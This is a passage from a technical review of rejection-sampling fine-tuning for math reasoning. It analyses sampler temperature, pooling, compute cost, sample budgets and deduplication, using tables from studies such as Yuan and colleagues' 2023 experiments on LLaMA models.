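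Someone who mainly wants coverage can divide the budget unevenly across problems. In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) sample every problem a few times, then resample only those with no correct answer. In their example, each problem gets 2 samples in the first round, and those still unsolved get 10 in the second and 100 in the third. A problem with a 50% pass rate then uses 4.5 samples on average and yields 2.3 correct paths. A problem with a 1% pass rate uses about 100 samples and yields one correct path on average, with a 68% chance of at least one. A fixed budget of 100 samples per problem would yield an average of 50 correct paths for the easier problem and one for the harder. The staged schedule saves most of the computation on easy problems, but it misses the rare paths that more samples would have found there.

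### Temperature

The more unevenly the sampler spreads its probability across paths, the fewer distinct paths it yields. Raising the temperature makes the spread more even. The sampler divides each token's raw score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so going from 0.7 to 1.0 reduces odds of 100 to 1 between two tokens to about 25 to 1.

Yuan and colleagues tried raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 for LLaMA-33B, which had largely memorised the human solutions and produced few alternatives. Correct paths per problem fell 7%, from 88.7 to 82.4, while distinct correct paths rose 72%, from 2.78 to 4.77. LLaMA-7B at 0.7 still produced slightly more distinct paths than LLaMA-33B at 1.0. The team did not search for the best temperature because sampling from the 33B model took too long.

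The yield formula shows why a less accurate sampler can produce more distinct paths. Suppose a higher temperature changes the four probabilities in the earlier example to 0.30, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02. The pass rate falls from 50.5% to 46%, but the expected yield at 100 samples rises from 3.3 to 3.9. The rarer kinds, which the original sampler was likely to miss, gain the most.

Raising the temperature helps only up to a point, because it also makes bad tokens more likely, and one bad token can ruin a long solution. In *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH500 was 73% with greedy decoding, 21% at a temperature of 2.0 and 1.4% at 3.0. At 3.0, 100 samples would contain only one or two correct paths on average.

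### Pooling several samplers

A kind of path that one model rarely generates may be common for another. Yuan and colleagues combined 100 samples from each of four models (LLaMA and LLaMA 2, at 7B and 13B) and removed duplicates. This left 12.84 distinct paths per problem, compared with 5.19 to 5.29 for each model alone. Adding 100 samples from LLaMA-33B raised the total only to 13.65.

In a Venn diagram of the five-model pool, each of the four smaller models was the only source of about 15% of the paths, while LLaMA-33B was the only source of 6.5%. At least two models found each path in the remaining third.

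These shares overstate how different the models are, because when many paths are rare, two batches of samples from the same model will also each contain paths that the other lacks. It would be fairer to compare the pool with 400 samples from one model. Yuan and colleagues did not run that comparison, but if LLaMA-7B's yield had kept growing by a third with each doubling of the samples, it would have reached about 9.3 paths. The pool's 12.84 is well above that, so the differences between the models probably contributed to its higher yield.

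### What the samples cost

Yuan and colleagues estimated how many floating-point operations (FLOPs) it takes to draw 100 samples for every GSM8K training problem. Dividing their estimates by the number of distinct paths gives the FLOPs per path. The table assumes that sampling from LLaMA-33B takes the same number of FLOPs at each temperature.

| Sampler | Total FLOPs | Distinct paths per problem | FLOPs per distinct path |
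|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5.25 | 3.6 × 10¹³ |
| LLaMA-13B | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5.26 | 6.6 × 10¹³ |
| Four smaller models, pooled | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 12.84 | 8.3 × 10¹³ |
| LLaMA-33B, temperature 1.0 | 6.9 × 10¹⁸ | 4.77 | 19 × 10¹³ |
| LLaMA-33B, temperature 0.7 | 6.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.78 | 33 × 10¹³ |

At a temperature of 0.7, each distinct path from LLaMA-33B took about nine times as much compute as one from LLaMA-7B. Sampling from the pool of four smaller models took only slightly more compute than sampling from LLaMA-33B and yielded more than four times as many distinct paths.

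LLaMA-7B alone uses the least compute per path on average, but each new path takes more compute as the budget grows. Its second 50 samples take about 7 × 10¹³ FLOPs per new path, twice its average over all 100. If its yield kept growing at the same rate, LLaMA-7B would need about 860 samples to match the pool's 12.84 paths. That would take 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about 1.5 times as many as the pool.

All of these amounts of compute are small next to pre-training. Sampling from LLaMA-7B took about 10 GPU-hours and eight times as many FLOPs as its SFT, but about 1/30,000 as many as its pre-training. Fine-tuning it on the five-model pool took 3.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, more than twice as many as sampling from LLaMA-7B.

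### Weaker samplers at equal compute

The cost figures raise the question of whether a large model is worth using as a sampler at all. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared samplers that had the same computing budget instead of the same number of samples. A model with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ FLOPs to generate a token. If both models write solutions of similar length, the budget that buys $S_{\text{large}}$ samples from the larger model buys

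$$S_{\text{small}} = \frac{P_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}}\,S_{\text{large}}$$

samples from the smaller one. For Google's Gemma2-27B and Gemma2-9B, the ratio is 3. Bansal and colleagues compared 1 sample with 3 (the low budget) and 10 samples with 30 (the high budget). They then fine-tuned three learners on each model's correct solutions. The table shows the percentage by which the 9B model's data did better than the 27B model's.

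| Measure | MATH, low | MATH, high | GSM8K, low | GSM8K, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 11% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| Unique correct solutions per problem | 86% | 125% | 134% | 158% |
| Accuracy of Gemma-7B | 6% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Accuracy of Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2% | 1.5% | about 0 |
| Accuracy of Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The 9B model's advantage comes from drawing more samples. With three times as many samples as the 27B model, it produced only 1.9 to 2.6 times as many unique correct solutions, so it produced fewer per sample. When Bansal and colleagues trained on one sample per problem from each model, the 27B model's data was better. This differs from the 2023 results, where the smaller models found more distinct paths even with the same number of samples. LLaMA-33B had been fine-tuned on the problems it was sampling, while the Gemma2 samplers were pre-trained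 models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. The 2023 results also counted distinct equation lists, while Bansal and colleagues counted unique solutions.

Each accuracy gain is small. Even at 50% accuracy, a 6% relative gain is only 3 points, which is well within sampling error on the 500 MATH test problems. The consistent direction of the gains across learners and datasets is better evidence, although the comparisons share training data and test problems, so they are not independent.

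The weaker sampler also makes more mistakes that the answer check misses. Bansal and colleagues estimated from 50 solutions per model that wrong reasoning behind a right answer was 7% more common in the 9B model's data than in the 27B model's on MATH, and 2% more common on GSM8K. Models trained on the 9B model's data did not make more of these errors than those trained on the 27B model's data.

The smaller model's samples are less useful when there are no reference answers to check them against. Without them, more than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma2 models were wrong. Using a language model as a judge cut this to about 25%, but the 27B model's data gave slightly better results with or without the judge. The smaller model's advantage was also less clear in programming. At the high budget, the two models had similar coverage on a set of short Python tasks, and the 27B model's data was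 better for training Gemma-7B.

A second comparison matched the samplers by price, which is only a rough guide to computation but is what most users pay. In August 2024, output from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 35 times as much as output from Gemini 1.5 Flash. One sample per problem from Pro covered 61.1% of the MATH training problems, while 35 from Flash covered 81%. Models trained on the Flash data were 10.9% to 31.6% more accurate, in relative terms, than models trained on the Pro data. Even five samples per problem from Flash, at a seventh of the cost of one from Pro, covered 69% and gave better training results than the Pro data.

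A weaker model is the better choice at a fixed budget if the extra samples it allows make up for its lower accuracy. *Large Language Monkeys* found that the coverage curves of models in the same family have similar slopes and differ mostly by a horizontal shift. Because the number of samples is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the weaker model needs a roughly constant multiple of the stronger model's samples to reach the same coverage. The weaker model is therefore the better choice when the same budget allows more than that multiple of samples.

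Pooling samples from two models does not automatically help at equal compute. Bansal and colleagues combined 5 samples from Gemma2-27B with 15 from Gemma2-9B and covered 68.8% of the MATH problems, slightly fewer than the 70.7% covered by 30 samples from the 9B model alone. They report 43% elsewhere for the same 30-sample set, so the exact coverage levels are uncertain. The mixed data was also worse than the 9B data for training two of the three learners.

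Later work on long reasoning traces also found that a stronger sampler does not guarantee better training data. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many learners. Teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse learners than QwQ-32B did, but a small teacher, Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, could also be ineffective for the larger Qwen-3-14B. No simple rule based on size or model family predicted the best pairing, so a sampler's quality depends on more than how many distinct paths it yields per FLOP.

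### Random embedding injection

Another way to get more from a fixed number of samples is to vary the prompt, for example by rewording it or asking for different strategies. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) found that varying the prompt improved pass@100 on programming problems more for weaker models than for stronger ones.

*From Noise to Diversity* instead appends a short series of random vectors, for example 20, to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens in the model. For every sample, the method draws new random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance as the entries in the model's embedding table.

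The random vectors mainly affect the start of the solution, because they share the model's attention with the real tokens and their share shrinks as the solution grows. Early on, they can change which token is the most probable. Temperature can't do this, because it doesn't change the tokens' ranking. The first choices therefore vary more between samples, and the rest of each solution can proceed almost normally. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct at a temperature of 1.0, adding the vectors left accuracy on MATH500 at 73.3% and raised the average cosine distance between solutions to the same problem from 0.061 to 0.088.

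The experiment closest to RFT used a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and 32,737 problems that it had solved at most once in four attempts. The researchers drew eight new samples per problem with and without the random vectors, then fine-tuned the same model on the correct solutions.

| Measure | Ordinary sampling | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 23.75% | 49.68% |
| Correct samples | 5.54% | 17.45% |
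| Average accuracy after fine-tuning | 42.11% | 43.77% |

The average accuracy is over five mathematics benchmarks, without random vectors at test time. Before fine-tuning, it was 40.26%.

Coverage doubled, but the share of correct samples tripled, and a higher pass rate would itself raise coverage. Greater diversity was therefore not the only cause and may not have been the main one. The choice of problems also favoured the new method, because ordinary sampling had done badly on them. A different sampler of equal ability would probably do somewhat better on such problems, just as a second student would on questions selected because the first got them wrong.

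The fine-tuning gain of 1.66 points is about three times the standard deviation across the three data-collection runs, which was 0.54 for each method. Its cause is harder to identify because the two models trained on different amounts of data. The random vectors produced about 46,000 correct solutions, compared with 15,000 from ordinary sampling. Each model trained for one pass over its own data, so the better model had about three times as many training examples, and these also covered more problems.

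## How accuracy changes with the number of samples per problem

The most direct way to measure how extra samples affect accuracy is to train the same model at several sampling budgets and keep everything else the same. Yuan and colleagues did this in 2023, fine-tuning each model on reasoning paths it had generated itself.

### The 2023 scan

They used the GSM8K samples from LLaMA (7B, 13B and 33B) and LLaMA 2 (7B and 13B) described in the previous section. For the four smaller models, they built a training set at each of seven budgets between 1 and 100 samples per problem. They trained LLaMA-33B on its own paths only at *k* = 100, where it did no better than after SFT.

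Every RFT run trained the learner for three epochs on the distinct correct paths it had generated and the human-written solutions. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems that each model then solved with one greedily decoded solution.

| Samples (*k*) | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA 2-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA 2-13B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 35.9 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 50.0 | 42.6 |
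| 1 | 37.6 | 43.4 | 42.7 | 52.1 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 51.9 | 45.4 |
| 6 | 39.5 | 45.6 | 46.8 | 52.2 | 46.0 |
| 12 | 41.6 | 45.3 | 48.0 | 53.1 | 47.0 |
| 25 | 40.9 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 52.6 | 46.5 |
| 50 | 40.7 | 47.0 | 49.4 | 54.5 | 47.9 |
| 100 | 41.7 | 47.5 | 49.1 | 54.8 | 48.3 |

The four models gained 4.8 to 6.1 points between SFT and *k* = 100 samples per problem, more than the 3.8 points that the choice of test problems could plausibly explain. On average, the first three samples per problem gave nearly half of the gain, and the first 12 gave about three quarters. The other 88 added 1.3 points.

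The changes between neighbouring budgets are much less reliable, and 7 of the 24 are decreases. In the largest decrease, LLaMA-13B falls from 48.0% at 12 samples to 46.0% at 25, before rising to 49.4% at 50. Chance is a better explanation for this dip than the added training examples (about 6,000 in the first step and 7,000 in the second), so any single cell in the table is a poor guide to the best budget.

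### Accuracy against distinct paths

When the budget increased from 12 to 100 samples per problem, LLaMA-7B's distinct paths per problem rose from 2.20 to 5.25, but its accuracy only went from 41.6% to 41.7%. These results give only weak support to Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that the number of distinct paths is the key factor in how well RFT works.

The other three models had almost the same increase in distinct paths, and their accuracy did rise over this range, by 2.2 points for LLaMA 2-7B, 1.1 for LLaMA-13B and 1.7 for LLaMA 2-13B. None of these gains is clearly distinguishable from zero, because even a problem-by-problem comparison with a correlation of 0.5 would need a gap of about 2.7 points. The average gain over all four models, 1.3 points, is about 1.9 standard errors if the four comparisons are independent, which they may not be because they share the same test problems.

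The flat stretch in LLaMA-7B's accuracy is also only weak evidence that more paths have no effect. The uncertainty is 2.7 points in either direction, so a measured gain of 0.1 points is compatible with a true gain of 1.3. The scan therefore suggests a small benefit beyond 12 samples but can't establish one for any particular model.

The accuracy gain per additional distinct reasoning path shrank as the number of samples grew. Going from 1 to 12 samples added about one distinct path per problem and 3 points of accuracy on average. Going from 12 to 100 added about three more paths and 1.3 points, or roughly 0.4 points per path.

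Yuan and colleagues expected diminishing returns because sampling more paths per problem adds no new problems. The quality of the later paths may also contribute, since many of the rare ones are probably reorderings or flawed solutions. Nobody checked how the share of flawed paths changed with *k* in this experiment, so this is a guess.

A rough description of the scan is a straight line for each model, relating its accuracy $A$ to the logarithm of its distinct paths per problem $D$:

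$$A = a + b\,\log_2 D.$$

The slope $b$ is the number of points gained each time the number of distinct paths, $D$, doubles. Fitting the seven budgets gives 1.6 for LLaMA-7B, 1.7 for LLaMA 2-7B, 2.5 for LLaMA-13B and 1.4 for LLaMA 2-13B. Since $D$ grows much more slowly than the number of samples, $k$, doubling $k$ adds only about 0.6 points on average.

Even this slope may reflect longer training as well as more distinct paths, because the larger training sets took more updates. If RFT used SFT's batch size of 128, three epochs took about 175 updates for SFT, 280 for RFT at *k* = 1 and 1,100 at *k* = 100. However, a run that kept all the duplicates at *k* = 100 made about eight times as many updates as the deduplicated run and reached similar accuracy, so more updates do not keep raising accuracy by themselves.

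### How much a repeated run could differ

Yuan and colleagues report one accuracy for each setting, with no error bars, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Repeating the sampling step would also produce different reasoning paths.

The accuracies in the scan scatter around the four fitted lines with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, which gives an indirect estimate of this noise. This is larger than the 0.6 points gained from an average doubling of the budget. It would therefore take about 18 runs at each of two neighbouring budgets for a 0.6-point difference to reach two standard errors. Comparing 12 samples with 100 would take about four runs at each, because the expected difference is about twice as large. Repeating the runs would not remove the error from having only 1,319 test problems.

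In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with three seeds on 4,901 correct solutions to 2,556 geometry problems, selected from a larger pool of rejection-sampled solutions. They then drew 16 solutions per problem from each of the three models on 441 hard problems. On average, a single sample was correct 24.2% of the time, and 68.9% of the problems had at least one correct sample.

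The totals were fairly stable across seeds. Between 132 and 142 problems had no correct sample, so pass@16 ranged from 67.8% to 70.1%. The number of problems with at least three correct samples varied even less, from 209 to 214.

The results for individual problems varied much more between seeds. For 75 of the 441 problems, one seed produced only one or two correct samples and another produced three or more. Some of these differences would appear even without retraining. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has a 49% chance of getting one or two correct answers in 16 attempts and a 44% chance of getting three or more, so two batches from the same model would often differ in this way.

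A 2.3-point range in pass@16 does not translate directly to greedy accuracy on GSM8K, which is a different measure on an easier task. But it does show that two RFT models can differ by one or two points without any change to the method. Published error bars often leave out this variation. Yue and Qu calculated their main confidence intervals by resampling the test problems while holding the trained models fixed, and they note that these intervals exclude the uncertainty from retraining.

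### Pooled samples

In the 2023 experiment, Yuan and colleagues pooled samples from the four smaller models, which gave 12.84 distinct paths per problem and about 104,000 training examples. They trained each of the four models on this set and got the highest accuracies in the experiment.

The table compares the pool with each model's own samples at *k* = 100. The last column estimates the accuracy each model might have reached with 12.84 distinct paths of its own, based on extending its fitted line. "Stronger" means a sampler had higher accuracy than the learner after SFT.

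| Learner | Stronger samplers in the pool | Own 100 samples | Pool | Estimate from own trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 3 | 41.7 | 49.3 | 44.1 |
| LLaMA 2-7B | 2 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1 | 49.1 | 52.1 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 0 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 56.4 |

LLaMA-7B gained 7.6 points from the pool, while LLaMA 2-13B gained 0.6. The number of added paths was almost the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference, but the paths came from different models. For LLaMA-7B, the pool added paths from three better models, which makes the training partly a form of distillation. LLaMA 2-13B was the strongest of the four samplers, so all of its added paths came from weaker models.

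The gap is probably partly due to stronger models having less to gain, whichever model generates the paths. But training on their own 100 samples improved these two models by similar amounts, 5.8 and 4.8 points. To explain the whole gap, this tendency would have to become much steeper between 5 and 13 paths per problem.

The pool also narrowed the accuracy gap between models of the same size. After SFT, LLaMA 2-7B was 5.7 points ahead of LLaMA-7B. Training each model on its own samples left the lead at 5.8 points, while training both on the pool cut it to 1.0. Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that enough training data can make up for weaker pre-training. Distillation would also produce this result, since the weaker model now learns from solutions the stronger one generated.

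The distillation explanation fits some rows better than others. LLaMA 2-7B had two stronger samplers in its pool, yet it finished only about half a point above the estimate from its trend. LLaMA-13B and LLaMA 2-13B finished about a point below theirs. Only LLaMA-7B did much better than its estimate, by about 5 points. Its results between 25 and 100 samples might have been low by chance, which would lower the estimate and make the pool look better. The estimates also assume that the trend continues to more than twice as many paths as any single model produced.

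Yuan and colleagues did not train LLaMA-7B on LLaMA 2-13B's paths. This simple experiment could have separated the two effects, because it would have changed which model generated the paths while leaving their number almost the same.

Adding LLaMA-33B's samples to the training pool did not change the average accuracy of the four models trained on it, even though LLaMA-33B was more accurate than all four. A stronger sampler apparently helps little if it mostly repeats solutions already in the pool.

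The pool improved LLaMA 2-13B's majority-vote accuracy more than its greedy accuracy. With votes over 100 samples, the model scored 61.7% after SFT, 65.4% after training on its own paths and 69.1% after training on the pool. The pool's advantage over the model's own paths was 3.7 points, about two standard errors, compared with 0.6 points under greedy decoding. The extra paths may therefore have improved the model's full range of solutions more than its single most likely one. For LLaMA-7B, the pool raised majority-vote accuracy from 52.7% to 61.8%.

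### More solutions from a stronger teacher

Two other experiments varied the number of solutions per problem, but used solutions written by a much stronger model. They test whether accuracy keeps rising when the solutions are high quality from the start.

*MuggleMath* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to write five variations of every GSM8K training problem, for example by changing the numbers or adding a condition. GPT-4 then answered each new problem five times at a temperature of 1.0. Removing badly formatted answers left about 30,000 examples in each round of responses. Li and colleagues added one to five rounds to the original training set and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, LLaMA 2-7B and LLaMA 2-13B for three epochs.

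With one response per new problem, LLaMA-7B reached 53.0% on GSM8K, LLaMA 2-7B 57.0% and LLaMA 2-13B 65.5%. The two 7B models improved up to three responses and then stopped. LLaMA 2-13B kept improving up to five, at a slower but roughly steady rate. In the 2023 scan, LLaMA-7B's accuracy flattened at 12 or more samples per problem, but that count is not directly comparable with the three responses here because only about half of the samples were correct and most of those were duplicates.

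The new problems had no reference answers to check against, so this was not quite RFT. Li and colleagues instead tried keeping only the responses that agreed with the majority answer. Models trained on the filtered data generally did worse than models trained on the same amount of unfiltered data. They suggested that even GPT-4's wrong responses might help a weak model, or that the filter had thrown out whole problems on which no two responses agreed.

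Another of their experiments makes the second explanation more likely. They took about 20,500 problems on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had given mixed answers, and used the majority answer to label one response to each problem as right and another as wrong. Further training on the wrong responses raised a LLaMA 2-7B model's accuracy from 41.6% after SFT to 46.1%, while further training on the right responses raised it to 58.7%. Since right responses worked far better when the problems were the same, filtering probably seemed to hurt because it removed hard problems.

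He, Liang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with long reasoning traces in *DeepMath-103K*. They collected about 103,000 mathematics problems, most of them hard, and generated three solutions to each with DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They kept a problem only if all three solutions reached the same answer and that answer matched the source's, where the source gave one. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on either the first solution or all three. Both training sets contained the same problems, so coverage could not affect the comparison.

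| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | One solution | Three solutions | Gain from two more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.8 | 69.2 | 74.1 | 4.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 35.3 | 47.3 | 50.0 | 2.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.8 | 35.9 | 40.2 | 4.3 |
| Minerva Math | 16.2 | 29.8 | 34.1 | 4.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 13.8 | 1.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.4 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 5.3 |

Each score is averaged over 16 sampled solutions per problem. The gain on AIME 2025 is large in relative terms but equals only 1.6 more problems solved out of 30, on average. On AIME 2024, the gain is less than half a problem. The MATH500 results are more reliable, and accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, so two more solutions per problem very probably helped.

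Tripling the number of solutions produced an average gain of 3.8 points. On the averaged trend of the 2023 scan, tripling the number of distinct paths would add about 2.8 points. The two experiments used different models and tests, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but the results don't suggest that long traces need a very different rule.

It is unknown whether the three solutions used different methods. He et al. call them distinct but selected them for agreeing on the answer, and, as with other long traces, solutions with different wording can follow the same strategy. If both runs made the same number of passes over their data, the model trained on three solutions per problem also had three times as many training updates. The improvement could therefore come from more varied reasoning, more training, or both.

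### The shape of the curve

In the 2023 scan, accuracy rose quickly over the first dozen samples and slowly afterwards. The slowdown is less obvious on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of *k* added an average of 0.85 points up to 12 samples and 0.42 points from there to 100. The smaller gain per doubling could be the start of a plateau or noise around a steady rise.

Yuan and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts accuracy from quantities such as model size or the amount of data. They explained that many of their numbers were estimates and that the pre-training losses, prompts and fine-tuning settings of the various models might not be comparable. Those problems mainly affect comparisons between models. A law for *k* within a single model runs into a different difficulty, which is that very different formulas fit the data about equally well. Two examples for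 the average accuracy of the four models are

$$A_1(k) = 44.2 + 0.62\,\log_2 k \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_2(k) = 49.5 - 5.5\,k^{-0.3}.$$

The first formula predicts that accuracy rises by the same amount each time the number of samples doubles, while the second predicts that it levels off at 49.5%. Both typically miss the seven measured averages by about 0.4 points. At 1,000 samples per problem, the first predicts 50.4% and the second 48.8%. The first formula must eventually fail, since accuracy can't exceed 100% and a problem has a limited number of sensible solutions, but the data don't show at how many samples this happens.

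Li and colleagues could more easily fit a law to the number of problems, because each doubling of new problems, with one response to each, added 5 to 7 points, far more than the noise. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the data size, and their formula predicted the results for a larger training set to within 0.6 points for all three models. They did not fit a formula to the number of responses per problem, where the gains were smaller and the 7B models stopped improving after three responses.

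The choice of variable is another obstacle. A law written in terms of *k* would hold only for one sampler at one temperature, since both affect how many distinct paths *k* samples yield. Using the number of distinct paths instead would make the law depend on the rule for removing duplicates, and the results from the pool suggest it would also depend on which model generated the paths.

More computation would help with at least part of this. Drawing 1,000 samples per problem from LLaMA-7B would take only about 100 GPU-hours. At that budget the two formulas differ by 1.6 points. A few repeated runs of each of the four models would probably be enough to detect that gap.

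## Whether distinct paths help more than repeated ones

The 2023 scan can't separate the effect of new kinds of path from the effect of longer training. One way to separate them is to add examples without new kinds of path. Yuan and colleagues did this by training four models on every correct path, including duplicates.

### Keeping the duplicates

Both training sets came from the same 100 samples per problem. The first was the deduplicated set from the scan, with about 47,000 examples. The second kept every correct path, for a total of about 400,000. Training on each set lasted three epochs (passes over the set). The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

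| Learner | Duplicates removed | Duplicates kept | Change from keeping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 41.7 | 43.6 | +1.9 |
| LLaMA 2-7B | 47.5 | 46.7 | −0.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 49.1 | 46.9 | −2.2 |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 54.8 | 53.7 | −1.1 |
| Average | 48.3 | 47.7 | −0.6 |

None of these changes reaches the 2.7 points that even a problem-by-problem comparison would probably need. The duplicates did add training time. By Yuan and colleagues' estimate, training on the 110,000 examples of their largest pool took 9 GPU-hours for a 7B model and 62 for a 13B model. At that rate, removing the duplicates cuts training from about 33 to 4 GPU-hours for a 7B model, and from about 225 to 26 for a 13B model. The saving is probably larger for the better models, because the listed size of 400,000 examples fits LLaMA-7B, while LLaMA 2-13B generated enough correct paths for about 540,000.

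This result shows that once a model has trained on one example of each list of equations, dozens more examples with the same lists add little. It doesn't show how much distinct paths help, because both sets contain the same lists. Measuring that would require two sets of equal size, such as one with five different paths to each problem and one with five versions of a single path.

Keeping the duplicates also cut the share of human-written solutions in the training set from 16% to about 2% and increased the share of easy problems. Either change could have lowered accuracy and hidden some benefit from the longer training.

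### Training sets of equal size

Yuan and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B on fractions of the set with duplicates, which allows a rough comparison with deduplicated sets of equal size. They don't explain how they drew the fractions. If they picked paths at random, a sixteenth of the correct paths from 100 samples per problem is roughly what 6 samples per problem would have produced. Each fraction can then be compared with two deduplicated sets, the one closest to it in size and the one generated from about as many samples.

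| Fraction kept | Examples | Accuracy with duplicates | Deduplicated, similar size | Deduplicated, similar number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 12,500 | 37.5 | 37.6 (12,000) | 39.0 (*k* = 3) |
| 1/16 | 25,000 | 38.3 | 41.6 (22,000), 40.9 (28,000) | 39.5 (*k* = 6) |
| 1/8 | 50,000 | 41.1 | 41.7 (47,000) | 41.6 (*k* = 12) |
| 1/4 | 100,000 | 41.2 | – | 40.9 (*k* = 25) |
| 1/2 | 200,000 | 43.9 | – | 40.7 (*k* = 50) |
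| All | 400,000 | 43.6 | – | 41.7 (*k* = 100) |

At similar sizes, the deduplicated sets did as well or better. They led by 2.6 and 3.3 points at about 25,000 examples, but the gaps were only 0.1 points near 12,000 examples and 0.6 points near 50,000.

These gaps don't grow with the difference in distinct paths. If drawn at random, the set of 50,000 would have about 2.2 distinct paths per problem, while the deduplicated set of 47,000 has 5.25. This is by far the largest difference among the three sizes, but the gap is only 0.6 points. Near 25,000 examples, the counts are much closer (about 1.7 against 2.2 or 2.9) and the gap is larger. The most likely reason is noise, since each entry comes from a single training run.

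The last column compares sets with about the same variety. Removing duplicates seems to help slightly when there are few samples and hurt when there are many. The small benefit with few samples may come from the human-written solutions, because the deduplicated sets keep all 7,473 of them, whereas a random 1/32 would keep about 230. The harm with many samples is probably weak evidence for keeping duplicates, because the other three models did slightly worse with them at *k* = 100.

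Other ways of drawing the fractions would change the comparison only a little. If Yuan and colleagues had added all the human-written solutions to each fraction, the smaller sets would be about 7,000 examples larger. The 1/16 set would then be closest in size to the deduplicated set of 35,000, which scored 40.7%, and the gap would be 2.4 points. They probably didn't draw whole problems, because a 1/32 fraction would then cover only about 230 problems, and LLaMA-7B scored below 10% after training on the human-written solutions to that many.

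One comparison between datasets of similar size shows a much larger gap. LLaMA-7B's accuracy was 8.1 points higher after training on about 104,000 paths pooled from four models than after training on 100,000 paths, including duplicates, from LLaMA-7B alone. Much of this gap may come from distillation.

### One solution per problem against several

Singh and colleagues compared training on one solution per question with training on several, using the MATH dataset. They took the roughly 5,000 training questions for which their PaLM 2 model had found at least one correct solution. Training on one randomly chosen correct model solution per question gave better results than training on the human-written solutions for the same questions. Their full method, which used several solutions per question, did better still.

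The second improvement doesn't isolate the effect of the number of solutions. The full method ran for three rounds, each sampling from the model that the previous round had improved, while the one-solution version ran for a single round. The full method therefore had more solutions, and they came from a better sampler.

The same difficulty affects their distillation test, in which the small PaLM 2-S was trained on solutions from the large PaLM 2-L. Training on one teacher solution to each of about 5,000 questions worked better than training on human-written solutions, even though the human set covered more questions. The version with several solutions per question took them from the teacher's final round, so the teacher changed along with the number of solutions.

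A third experiment comes closer to testing the sampling budget. Singh and colleagues drew three times the usual number of solutions per problem from the pre-trained PaLM 2-L and trained once, which gave 40.3% on MATH. Drawing the usual number in each round instead gave 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. Three rounds use the same total number of samples, so the samples apparently helped more when some came from an improved model.

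The 1.6-point gap is borderline. With 5,000 test problems, a gap of about 1.4 points would be statistically significant if the results were compared problem by problem, but it would have to be about 1.9 if only the totals were compared. The advantage of extra rounds also didn't carry over to programming, where a second round lowered accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, since they had only 2,342 programming problems to train on.

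### Many passes over a few long traces

The results so far suggest that repetition mostly neither helps nor hurts. The strongest evidence that it can help a lot comes from *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026). ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer.) Under a fixed update budget, the study compared training on more examples with training for more epochs on fewer examples.

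The training data were long reasoning traces (up to 10,000 tokens each) by stronger models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and general conversation. With one example per update, a budget of 51,200 updates allows one epoch on 51,200 examples, 32 epochs on 1,600, or any combination in between. Kopiczko and colleagues started a separate training run from the pre-trained model for each combination. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions.

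| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B more than doubled its accuracy with 1/32 of the data. The AIME scores are noisy, but the gap is too large and too consistent across models and benchmarks to be chance. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate using the run with one epoch on 51,200 examples, so it did not favour repetition.

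The gains stopped roughly when the models had memorised their training data. Olmo3-7B's most probable next token matched the training text 76% of the time after one epoch, 98% after 16 and 100% after 32. The smaller Qwen3-4B memorised faster, and its accuracy peaked at 8 epochs. Further repetition did not hurt Olmo3-7B, but Qwen3-4B lost more than half of its best accuracy.

### Unfinished answers

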